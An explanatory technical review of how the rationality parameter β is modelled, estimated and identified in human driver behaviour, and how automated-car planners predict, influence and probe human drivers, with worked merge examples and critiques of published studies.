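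Drivers who choose precisely can look erratic if a researcher cannot observe their motives, as in McFadden's random-utility account. Suppose that for late drivers going is worth 2 points more than yielding, and that for everyone else the two are worth the same. Half the drivers are late, and all have β = 3. Late drivers then go 99.8 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, so 75 per cent go overall. A researcher who cannot tell who is late, and assumes that going is worth the average of 1 point more to every driver, will estimate β at 1.09. If the researcher recorded who was late, the estimate would be 3.

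Watching the same driver more than once helps distinguish the two explanations. If each choice were an independent error, a driver would yield at two merges in a row 6 per cent of the time. If the variation instead comes from the hidden difference between late and unhurried drivers, this happens 12.5 per cent of the time, because a driver who yields once is probably not late. Most traffic recordings are too short for this test.

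### The price of thinking

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a decision maker with a habit. In a driving version, P₀(a) is the probability that the driver would take option a before giving any thought to the present situation. Departing from the habit takes effort, and the driver's choice probabilities maximise

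Σ P(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) log(P(a)/P₀(a))

The first sum is the average value of the choice. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the habit and the final choice, which measures how much information the driver has processed, and 1/β is the price of each unit. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) accordingly describes the parameter as an exchange rate between information and utility. The solution is

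P(a) ∝ P₀(a) exp(βQ(a))

which is the ordinary softmax if the habit favours no option. Ortega and Braun point out that quantal response equilibrium is this special case.

In the merge example, going is worth 2 points and yielding 1, so a driver without a habit would average 1.50 by choosing at random. At β = 1, thinking raises the average to 1.73, and the model deducts 0.11 points for it. Going 95 per cent of the time instead of 73 would raise the average by another 0.22 points but increase the deduction by 0.39. At β = 3, the deduction for the same amount of information is a third as large, and going 95 per cent of the time becomes the best choice.

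This account predicts that when β is low because there's no time to think, the driver falls back on habit rather than choosing at random. Suppose a driver yields at 90 per cent of merges by habit. In the merge example, this driver goes 10 per cent of the time at β = 0, 23 per cent at β = 1 and 69 per cent at β = 3. A researcher who fitted the ordinary softmax to the 23 per cent would get a β of −1.2 and conclude that the driver favours the worse option.

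*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment with 30 people. The fitted β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount. Choices also shifted gradually from the habit towards the best option. The rise in β alone is equally consistent with β being a measure of error, because people make more mistakes when rushed. The shift away from the habit is better evidence for Ortega and Braun's account, although the experimenters inferred the habit from the same choices they used to estimate β.

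Ortega and Braun argue that a decision maker can balance the effort of thinking against its benefits without solving that trade-off explicitly. This matters because a driver who did solve it would face a harder problem than one who simply looked for the best option. Their decision maker draws options at random, remembers the best so far and stops when time or patience runs out. In their example, each option is worth between 1 and 10, each draw takes 0.02 off that value, and stopping after about 35 draws is best. The number of draws plays the role of β.

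This works less well for a driver with two options. If the driver is equally likely to think of going or yielding on each draw, the probability of finding the better option is 0.50 after one draw, 0.75 after two and 0.88 after three. These probabilities are the same whether the better option is ahead by a tenth of a point or by ten points, whereas under the softmax a mistake becomes less likely as the gap grows. Ortega and Braun prove that random search and the softmax give nearly the same probabilities when the number of draws is large, but with that many draws both almost always select the best option.

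Ortega and Braun also apply their formula to a person's beliefs about what will happen, with a separate β. When this β is zero, the person believes the true probabilities. A positive value makes the person optimistic, and a negative value makes them pessimistic. The 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues in effect sets this second β to 1, which is why it greatly overestimated the chance that the other driver would ease off. A model can therefore use different values of β for how precisely a driver chooses and how optimistic the driver is.

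### The observer's confidence

Fisac and colleagues, in their work on the quadcopter and the walker, treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's current behaviour, which they call model confidence. A person who steps around a puddle is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational under a model that doesn't include the puddle. On this view, a low β indicates a problem with the model and isn't evidence about the person's judgement.

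Suppose the person's goal is 4 metres away. A one-metre step at 45 degrees to the direct line makes the whole walk 0.37 metres longer, so in the model that step is worth 0.37 less than a step straight ahead. At β = 10, the person is about 40 times as likely to step straight ahead as to step diagonally. At β = 0.05, the two are almost equally likely, and the forecast spreads out in all directions.

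The robot keeps a list of about ten possible values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and gives each a weight b(β). After every observed action a, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(a | s, β) b(β) / Σ P(a | s, β′) b(β′)

where the sum runs over all the values β′ on the list. Each value gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the action. The forecast for the next step is then the average of the softmax predictions, using the new weights.

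The same update works for a driver. Suppose one option is worth 2 points more than the other, and the list contains only 0.1 and 3, with equal weight. The table shows how a single choice changes those weights.

| Driver's choice | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 3 | New weight on β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 0.550 | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Worse option | 0.450 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

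Before the choice, the forecast gives the better option a probability of 0.77. If the driver takes the worse one, the forecast for the next choice of the same kind falls to 0.55. The weight on β = 3 falls much faster than it recovers, because even a driver who chooses almost at random is fairly likely to make a good choice. The driver must take the better option nine times in a row to bring the weight back above one half. If the two options had equal value, the driver's choice would leave the weights unchanged, so the robot learns about β only when the model predicts a clear preference.

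Bayes' rule in this form assumes that β never changes, so after a long run of predictable behaviour, one worse choice barely changes the weights. If the driver takes the better option 20 times and then the worse one, the weight on β = 3 is still 0.999. Fisac and colleagues therefore let β drift. Between observations, they move all the weights slightly towards equality, so that older evidence gradually counts for less. If each step mixes in 5 per cent of an even split, the same sequence of choices reduces the weight on β = 3 to about 0.09. The weight also recovers faster from a bad choice at the start, after five better choices instead of nine.

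The robot can also be unsure of the person's goal. Fisac and colleagues recommend updating β and the goal jointly where this is practical, with a weight for every combination of the two, and they suggest that the same could be done for distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers. If a walker turns away from one known goal towards another, the weight moves to the second goal and β can stay high. If the walker heads for neither, no goal fits well and the weight moves to low values of β. Where a joint update would take too much computation, the robot can at least use a drop in β to decide when to re-estimate the rest of the model.

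To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then simulated a quadcopter flying through the same space. They compared the running estimate with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the robot's model, all three versions did about equally well. In the second setting, people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The running estimate kept the quadcopter further from the person than either fixed value and got it to its destination sooner. In the third, people visited two goals that were in the model and then returned to the start, which was not modelled as a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, but the running estimate was several seconds faster.

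These results show that updating β works better than fixing it at a value that makes predictions always very confident or always very uncertain. They don't show how much of the benefit a moderate fixed value, such as 1, would have given. The people in the quadcopter simulation were also recordings, so they could not step aside for it.

A low β makes the robot careful but doesn't explain what the person is doing. After the walker swerves around the spill, the forecast also gives more probability to every other direction, including back the way the walker came. A robot whose model included the spill could predict the detour and leave less room. Automated cars can likewise use a running estimate of β to decide how cautiously to plan around a particular driver.

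*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several people at once. The program represents each person by a large number of simulated walkers. Each walker draws a goal and a β of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 according to the current weights, then chooses its moves using the softmax. Running the walkers in parallel on a graphics processor allows 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Lu and colleagues describe β as the person's rationality and mention that it can also be interpreted as the robot's confidence, which doesn't change the calculation.

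### Values fitted to driving

Pham and colleagues fitted β to human driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's automated cars recorded in several American cities. Each driver's values depend on how everyone else drives, which depends on β, so the researchers solved the equilibrium again for each of seven candidate βs between 1 and 20. They then refined the candidate that made the human trajectories most probable. The fitted β averaged 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across traffic scenarios. It was about 9.1 for highway merges and about 5.4 for unprotected left turns, where the driver has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A second dataset, nuPlan, gave 6.8.

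Pham and colleagues interpret the difference between merges and left turns as a difference in rationality, but all four meanings of β can explain it. Drivers turning left may make more mistakes, have less time to think, or respond more to things the recordings leave out, such as a blocked view. The reward function may also describe merging better. The estimates may be less precise than they look. In a separate comparison, encoding a human action took an average of 2.85 bits at β = 5, 2.81 at β = 10 and 2.88 at β = 15, where fewer bits mean a better fit. These differences are small, and the β values for both merges and left turns lie between 5 and 15.

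Lian and colleagues let β vary with the distance to the point where the two cars' paths cross. As the car gets closer, the fitted value rises for the driver going straight, while for the driver turning left it peaks at 12 metres and then falls. They attribute such changes to the drivers' sense of collision risk and their interaction with each other. However, some of the pattern could easily be noise, because they estimated a separate β for each band of distance and also let the payoff weights vary with both cars' actions, all from 819 video frames.

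Their simulations also contain a second source of precision, which they set by hand. Each car's acceleration is a blend of the most probable action and the average over all actions. The share of the most probable action rises from 33 per cent at 12 metres from the crossing point to 100 per cent within the last metre. The simulated left-turning driver therefore becomes more decisive in this respect over the last 12 metres, even though the fitted β is falling.

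### Why the values cannot be compared

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, and these studies don't use the same scale, so their values don't show that drivers in one place are several times as rational as drivers in another. Lian and colleagues rescale their payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. With two options, a β of 2 then gives the better one a probability of at most 0.88, whereas on a scale from −1 to 1 the maximum would be 0.98. Pham and colleagues describe their reward only as bounded, without giving its features or range, so their β of 7.2 cannot be converted to another scale.

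The models also differ in the choices they give drivers. The driver going straight in the left-turn model has five possible accelerations. If one scores 1 and the others score 0, a β of 2 gives the best one a probability of only 0.65, and the other four share the rest. Pham and colleagues' drivers choose from a continuous range of actions and take future rewards into account, whereas the left-turn model scores only the next moment. Adding up rewards over a longer period usually widens the differences between options, so a smaller β produces the same behaviour.

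In some models, β acts as a preference weight rather than a measure of precision. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) models drivers who cut in front of another car, and gives each driver one β for distance, one for time to collision and one for progress. Each β can be negative. A driver with a positive β for progress and negative values for the other two cuts in fast and close. Most other models would describe this driver by a reward that favours speed over safety.

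Comparisons within one study should be safer, since the scale and the options can be the same for everyone. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) compared automated and human-driven cars in 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo dataset. A clustering program sorted the behaviour of the car changing lanes, and of the car behind it in the new lane, into "cooperative" and "defective". Chung and colleagues then fitted a quantal response equilibrium to predict these labels from eleven measurements taken before the lane change, such as speeds, accelerations and gaps.

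| Car | Facing | Lane changes | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes: automated | Human | 533 | 1.82 |
| Changing lanes: human | Automated | 1,706 | 1.54 |
| Changing lanes: human | Human | 5,397 | 1.23 |
| In the new lane: human | Automated | 533 | 2.35 |
| In the new lane: automated | Human | 1,706 | 2.18 |
| In the new lane: human | Human | 5,397 | 1.87 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that automated cars generally behave more deterministically than human drivers. Automated cars do have a higher β than humans when the other driver is human, whether that driver is changing lanes or being cut in on, but humans responding to an automated car have the highest β of all. The number of lane changes in each group predicts the order of the β values better than the type of driver does. In both roles, β is highest for the group with the fewest events and lowest for the group with the most.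 Each group has its own 36 utility coefficients, which can fit chance patterns more closely in 533 events than in 5,397. This could make choices in the smaller groups look more predictable than they are.

The fitting method also casts doubt on the published values of β. Doubling a group's β and halving its coefficients leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Chung and colleagues penalise large coefficients but not a large β, so their fitting criterion keeps improving as β rises and the coefficients shrink, until β reaches its upper limit of 10. All six published values are below 2.4, so they probably reflect where the search happened to stop, and the differences between them may have little to do with the drivers.

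Even a reliable estimate would not show that automated cars choose better. All the automated cars in the dataset belong to Waymo, so they are closer to one driver observed many times than to a population. The human group mixes thousands of people with different habits and reasons, which lowers β just as mixing late and unhurried drivers does. The fitted utility is also likely to suit the automated cars better, because the eleven measurements are the kind of information that driving software works from, whereas a human driver may respond to a gesture or a passenger's remark. Because the utility is fitted to what the cars do, an automated car that consistently waited too long before changing lanes could also get a high β.

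## Can the data separate what a driver wants from how noisily the driver chooses?

Recordings alone cannot separate a driver's preferences from the noise in the driver's choices. Even with unlimited data, the same driving fits both a careful chooser with weak preferences and a careless one with strong preferences. Economists call this a failure of identification. Researchers have to add assumptions, some of which change what the model predicts on a new road.

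### Only the product of β and reward counts

In the softmax formula, β always multiplies the value Q, so doubling every value and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore determine only the product of β and Q. The same is true for sequences of choices, because doubling every reward also doubles the value of every later situation.

Adding a second driver to the model doesn't separate reward from noise either. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show that in a quantal response equilibrium, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. A highly rational player in a low-stakes game can therefore behave exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes game.

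Most researchers therefore set β to 1 and fit reward weights that include its effect. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe this as standard in both machine learning and economics. Fixing β doesn't change the model's predictions, but the size of a fitted weight then depends on both how strongly the driver holds a preference and how consistently the driver acts on it. If one driver's weights are all twice as large as another's, the first driver may care twice as much about everything or may choose half as noisily.

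Reporting β separately requires fixing the scale of the reward in some other way. Virk and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Their program estimates the products of β and the weights, then uses the assumed length to separate them. A wrong length makes β wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights remained accurate in simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

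Fixing the weight of one feature is simpler and is harmless for a single driver, but comparisons between drivers then depend on which feature is fixed. Suppose that for driver A, the product of β and the weight is 2 for progress and −4 for closeness, and that for driver B it is 2 for progress and −8 for closeness.

| What the researcher fixes | β for A | β for B | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
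| Progress weight at 1 | 2 | 2 | B dislikes closeness twice as much |
| Closeness weight at −1 | 4 | 8 | B is twice as precise and cares half as much about progress |
| Length of the weights at 1 | 4.5 | 8.2 | B is nearly twice as precise, with different priorities |

All three descriptions predict the same driving. Each comparison of β assumes that whatever the researcher has fixed is the same for both drivers, and the recordings cannot show whether it is.

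Researchers can also set the reward's scale using information from outside the recordings. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses a calibration phase in which people act on a reward function that the experimenter gives them, so only β is unknown. An experimenter could pay drivers in a simulator for each second saved and fine them for each near miss. This β would apply on the road only if drivers chose with the same amount of noise there and the real stakes had a known value in money.

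### Moving reward from one moment to another

The timing of rewards is also ambiguous. Assign any number Φ(s) to each traffic situation s and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is called reward shaping. The driver receives γΦ for reaching a situation and pays Φ on leaving it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that softmax choices stay the same. With the signs used here, the value of each later situation falls by its Φ, so the new value of an action is

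Q̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a situation loses the same amount, and the softmax depends only on differences.

Suppose the ramp driver first chooses whether to accelerate and draw level with the main-road car or ease off and merge behind it. Merging behind ends the encounter. A driver who draws level then either goes ahead or yields. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Reward B is reward A after shaping, with Φ = 2 for being level and Φ = 0 otherwise.

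| Action | Reward A | Reward B | Probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −1 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Ease off | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Go, once level | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Yield, once level | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

A driver with reward A dislikes accelerating but does it for the chance to merge ahead, while a driver with reward B enjoys accelerating and gains nothing from merging ahead. No recording from this road can distinguish the two rewards.

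Rewards A and B make different predictions on another road. Suppose that the main-road driver there closes the gap half the time before the ramp driver draws level, and that the encounter ends with a reward of 0 when this happens. Reward A then predicts that 28 per cent of drivers accelerate, because the effort of accelerating is often wasted, while Reward B predicts 49 per cent.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity once one knows β, the discount factor and how each action changes the traffic situation. For any observed choice probabilities and any value function v, exactly one reward produces both:

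r(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The behaviour determines the first term but does not constrain v. With 1,000 situations and five actions in each, there are 5,000 rewards to find. The five probabilities in a situation add up to 1, so they supply only four independent numbers, or 4,000 in all. The remaining 1,000 unknowns are the values v(s), one for each situation. Kang traces the result to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and restates it for both fields.

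With v = 0 and β = 1, the reward of an action is the logarithm of its probability. Van der Laan and colleagues show that even this reward gives the correct difference in value between two ways of driving on the same road. In the example, accelerating and then going is worth 0.2 points less than easing off under reward A, reward B and the log probabilities. A researcher can therefore compare driving styles on a recorded road without knowing the true reward.

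Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. For a driver, the reward for easing off or yielding could always be 0. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction on preferences, which is true as long as the road stays the same. In the example, it gives a third reward, which predicts that the driver will accelerate 38 per cent of the time on the second road. If reward A is the true one, that forecast is 10 percentage points too high.

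A reward function with only a few features rules out most shaped versions, but some common features are close to shaping terms. One is the distance covered in each time step, which is the next position minus the current one. Without discounting, if every trajectory ends at the same place, the total distance is the same for all of them, so its weight has no effect on which one the driver chooses. If trajectories instead last a fixed time, faster ones end further along, and the weight does affect the choice.

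Many driving studies use clips of a few seconds and give no value to anything after the clip ends. Cao and colleagues show that knowing the final reward can make the rest of the reward function identifiable up to a constant, provided that the function doesn't change over time and the available actions lead to varied enough situations. But a final reward of zero is artificial for driving, because drivers care where they will be after the clip ends. A weight on speed learned from five-second clips may therefore partly measure how much drivers value being in a good position afterwards.

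### Different drivers can look like one noisy driver

Pooling drivers with stable differences in taste makes precise choices look noisy, just as pooling late and unhurried drivers did. Suppose the reward function makes going worth 1 point more than yielding, and that 73 per cent of drivers always go while the other 27 per cent always yield. A single softmax fitted to all of them gives β = 1, although nobody chose at random. As Rawat and Rust note, a driver who maximises expected reward almost always has one best action in each situation, and so has no reason to randomise.

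Noise and stable tastes predict different responses when the road changes. If a longer ramp adds 1 point to the value of going, the softmax with β = 1 predicts that the share of drivers who go will rise from 73 to 88 per cent. But if the drivers who always yield strongly dislike merging ahead, the extra point may not change any driver's choice. Seeing each driver at several merges would again help to tell the two explanations apart.

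Fitting each driver separately avoids the false noise that comes from pooling drivers, but it leaves the scale and timing of each driver's rewards ambiguous. When Huang and colleagues fitted individual highway drivers, they attributed one overtaking manoeuvre to the driver weighting speed more heavily than comfort. Fixing β at 1 doesn't affect that comparison, although the units of the features do. Comparing two drivers' raw speed weights is less reliable, because the more consistent driver will tend to have larger weights.

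A driver's preferences can also vary from one occasion to another. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) learned a range of cost functions for each driver from driving-simulator data, and report that this reproduced the driver's behaviour better than a deterministic model. The better match doesn't show that preferences changed, because a deterministic model also leaves out ordinary errors.

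### Can simplicity decide?

So far, assuming a softmax has limited the possible explanations of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals when the observer doesn't know how the person chooses. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. A planner might maximise the reward, or ignore it and follow a habit. Even if the observer knows the person's behaviour completely, every reward function fits that behaviour, because some planner always turns it into exactly what the person does.

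The natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. For a driver who yields at narrow gaps and goes at wide ones, the candidates include the following:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows these habits regardless |
| To act exactly as the driver does act | Always picks the best action |
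| To avoid acting that way | Always picks the worst action |
| To arrive soon and safely | Chooses sensibly, with some human errors |
| To arrive late and crash | Does the reverse of what would achieve this |

Any program for a pair must also be able to generate the driver's behaviour. The first three pairs require very little beyond that, so they are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the fourth, sensible pair needs a longer program because it also specifies how far the driver falls short in every situation. The last pair reverses both parts of the sensible one and is about equally complex. Watching the driver on more roads doesn't help, because all of these pairs can reproduce the behaviour everywhere.

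A version of the reversed pair also occurs in the softmax model. Changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves their product unchanged, so a driver who wants to crash but tends to choose the actions least likely to cause one behaves exactly like an ordinary driver. Researchers exclude this driver by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about preferences or rationality that cannot be derived from observation.

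They prove that the first three pairs are simple and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the first three. This is a weak point in their argument, because a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if drivers really do pursue goals imperfectly. Even so, the other pairs could reuse the same short program with a small addition. The sensible pair would then be only slightly simpler, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

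Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that the result matters but doesn't justify radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let a program interpret the psychology literature and learn the rest from it. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. For example, a driver who often takes narrow gaps and later calls them too narrow has probably misjudged them. Martin accepts that some labelling would still be needed.

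Few would dispute that drivers dislike crashes, but that assumption isn't enough to determine whether a driver who waits at a wide gap prefers to wait or has misjudged the gap. A model can predict the waiting without distinguishing these two explanations, but an automated car driving on that person's behalf would need to distinguish them.

### What other roads and trade-off ratios can add

If researchers accept the softmax, data from a second road can remove the timing ambiguity. In the example, a survey of the road where the gap often closes would show whether 28 or 49 per cent of drivers accelerate. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to fix the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in both and the effects of actions differ sufficiently. Two environments with different discount factors can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward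 Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping the reward separately for each environment can produce the same new reward in both, because the data then cannot exclude that new reward.

The method depends on some randomness in behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the identification result to several other forms of random choice, but not to people who always take the best action, because their choices show which option is better but not by how much.

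In practice, two roads that differ only slightly do little to separate reward from noise. If the gap on the second road closed 5 per cent of the time instead of half, rewards A and B would predict acceleration in 49 and 52 per cent of encounters, and telling them apart would take about 2,000 encounters instead of about two dozen. Cao and colleagues explain that, in general, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward when the environments are too alike. Recordings from a single intersection can leave some weights altogether undetermined.

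The drivers also need to have the same preferences and the same β on both roads. Less time to think could lower β on the second road. Under reward A, a fall in β from 1 to 0.28 would raise the predicted share who accelerate from 28 to 49 per cent, the same as under reward B. In this example, the drivers' next choice would distinguish a lower β from reward B, because with the lower β only 57 per cent of those who drew level would go ahead, instead of 73 per cent.

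Ratios of weights avoid the scale problem. The earlier fit to the narrow and wide gaps gave weights of 2.03 for progress and −3.72 for closeness, so drivers would give up 1.83 units of progress to avoid one unit of closeness. Assuming β = 2 would halve both weights but leave their ratio unchanged. If the features were travel time and risk, the ratio would be the number of seconds a driver would give up to avoid one unit of risk. Transport economists have long reported values of time as ratios like this.

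Using ratios of weights doesn't solve the pooling problem. Suppose half the drivers have weights of 4 for progress and −2 for closeness, and half have 4 and −10. Ignoring sign, their ratios of closeness to progress are 0.5 and 2.5. Fitting a single softmax to their combined choices at the same two gaps gives a ratio of 1.07, which describes neither group and differs from the average of the two ratios, 1.5. Shaping can also change ratios, since it can turn a dislike of accelerating into a liking for it.

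Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, therefore set conditions for interpreting such ratios in travel models, including the right set of options, a correct utility function and a fixed scale. They also ask researchers to state whether links between a traveller's repeated choices come from preferences, scale or distinct groups of travellers, and how to test this. They warn that reproducing observed routes is different from recovering preferences.

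When the data leave several rewards possible, a planner can keep all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across the remaining rewards, and uses the size of that loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the task. If only rewards A, B and the shaped versions between them remained possible, the safest single forecast for the second road would be that drivers accelerate 38 per cent of the time, with an error of at most about 10 percentage points. That may be precise enough for estimating traffic flow but not for deciding whether to close a gap in front of a particular driver.

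## How does an automated car plan with such a model of the driver?

An automated car on a ramp has to choose a plan before it is clear how the driver on the main road will react. With an estimate of that driver's reward, a planner can predict the reaction to each plan it considers and pick the one with the best predicted outcome for the car. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built such a planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, and a lot of later work extends it or tries to make it safer.

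### A plan that contains a prediction

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, starts from a full game in which neither side knows the other's reward, then gives it up for three reasons. Nobody can solve such a game fast enough for continuous driving, it is unclear which equilibrium to select, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks anyway. In the simpler version, the human treats the automated car's plan for the next few moments as fixed and makes the best response to it. With A for the automated car, H for the human and u for a sequence of steering and acceleration, the two nested problems are

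u_H\*(u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_A, u_H)

u_A\* = the u_A that maximises R_A(u_A, u_H\*(u_A))

In the merge game, the planner predicts that the human will yield if the car goes and go if the car yields. The car gets 2 points if it goes and 0 if it yields, so it goes.

Real plans vary continuously, so the planner improves a plan step by step and needs to know how the human's response shifts when the plan shifts. At the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must stay zero as u_A changes. Differentiating that condition gives

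du_H\*/du_A = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_A

Suppose n is how far the car has nudged into the human's lane, from 0 to 1, h is the human's acceleration in m/s², and R_H = −(h − 1)² − 3nh. The formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ · (−3) = −1.5, so a full nudge changes the human's acceleration from 1 m/s² to braking at 0.5 m/s². Doubling the weight on reaching the preferred acceleration would halve this effect, so the room the planner predicts it will gain by nudging in depends on the learned weights.

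The car carries out only the first action of its plan, then plans again from the new situation.

Sadigh used Levine and Koltun's local approximation to learn the human's reward from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes. The reward has five features: distance to the road edges, distance to the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car.

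### What the car did, and how people reacted

To test whether the car could influence a driver on purpose, Sadigh added a term to the car's reward that favoured a particular action by the driver. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove alongside the car in a simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals and seeing the road from above.

| Added reward for the car | What the car did | Effect on the participants | Test statistic |
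|---|---|---|---|
| The human drives slowly | Merged in front of the human | Lower speed | F(1, 160) = 228.5 |
| The human moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.6 |
| The human crosses first | Backed up slightly at the intersection | More of them crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.4 |

All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The optimisation produced the merging, blocking and reversing, which nobody had programmed as signals. The car also merged in front of people when its only aim was to reach its own goal faster. Participants slowed down less than the simulated driver that matched the planner's model exactly.

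The study supports the driver model less strongly than these statistics suggest. The large second numbers in brackets come from many observations of the same ten people. Sadigh also compared two rewards for the car, not two models of the human. Most drivers brake when someone pulls in front of them, and a planner with a much cruder model could have predicted that. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the baseline as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, but in Sadigh's account the control car only lacked the added reward.

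### Noise in the learning, none in the plan

The planner learns the human's reward by maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for noisy choices, but it then ignores that noise and predicts only the human's best response. Dragan's overview also treats the human as noisy for inference and as exactly optimal for planning.

In the merge game, the exact human always yields when the car goes, so the planner gives a collision zero probability and values going at 2 points. Raising the collision penalty therefore does not make the car more careful in this situation. A softmax human with β = 1 fails to yield 1.8 per cent of the time, so the car should go only if the collision penalty is below about 112 points. At β = 0.5, the limit falls to about 16.

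The error is greatest when the human is nearly indifferent. If yielding is better for the human by only a tenth of a point, the exact planner treats it as certain, while the softmax with β = 1 gives it a probability of 0.52. The exact planner can also make the car too timid. If going is better for the human by a tenth of a point, the planner rules out yielding, although under the softmax the human would yield almost half the time. Sadigh names planning with a probabilistic model of the human, instead of only the most probable action, as an important next step.

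Small errors in the learned reward matter for the same reason. Sadigh assumes that the true reward of any trajectory differs from the learned one by less than δ. The human could then prefer an action that scores up to 2δ below the predicted response, since the learned reward may be δ too low for that action and δ too high for the predicted one. A program searches these actions for the one that is worst for the car. It found an unsafe outcome in a lane change once δ reached 0.11, and at an intersection once δ reached 0.025. Sadigh then asked for 100 comparisons between pairs of trajectories and estimated from the answers that δ was 0.1, so the lane change passed narrowly and the intersection failed. The stated confidence level was 0.74, which is low for a safety margin.

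### Driving in order to learn

One driver's reward will not fit everyone, and watching may not reveal who is different. An attentive driver and one who is looking at a phone behave alike on an open road. Sadigh therefore let the car act to find out, by adding a second term to its reward:

r = r_A + λ · (H(b) − H(b′))

Here b is the car's probabilities for the driver's type before the driver reacts, b′ is those probabilities afterwards, H is entropy and λ sets the weight given to information. The term is large for actions to which the types would react differently. With this term, the car nudged into the next lane, braked lightly in front of the human or inched into an intersection. If the driver turned out to be distracted, the car moved back, braked less or reversed.

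Eight people drove against this car and against one that only watched, once while paying attention and once while playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were significantly better for both kinds of driver, and the passive car sometimes got the type wrong. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that probing also made the car more efficient, and they extend probing from driving style to intentions. For example, the car slows and shifts aside to make room to learn whether a driver wants to merge.

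There are two reasons for caution. First, Sadigh modelled distracted drivers by lowering the learned weight on avoiding collisions. This describes a driver who cares less about crashing rather than one who is on the phone and hasn't looked. Second, probing is risky. In some experiments, the car's basic reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, led it dangerously close to the other car and even into collisions.

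*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) applies the idea to estimating how fast a driver wants to go when the car in front is holding them back. In its simulation, a driver who would like to travel at 25 m/s is behind an automated car doing 20 m/s. An automated car that only watches concludes that the driver is content with the slower speed, and after 50 seconds it estimated the desired speed at 19.86 m/s. A car that alternated five seconds of watching with five of probing estimated it at 23.56 m/s. The car can then block drivers whose estimated desired speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, until they change to the faster lane. All the drivers were simulated, so it is unknown how a real person who wanted to go faster would react to being blocked.

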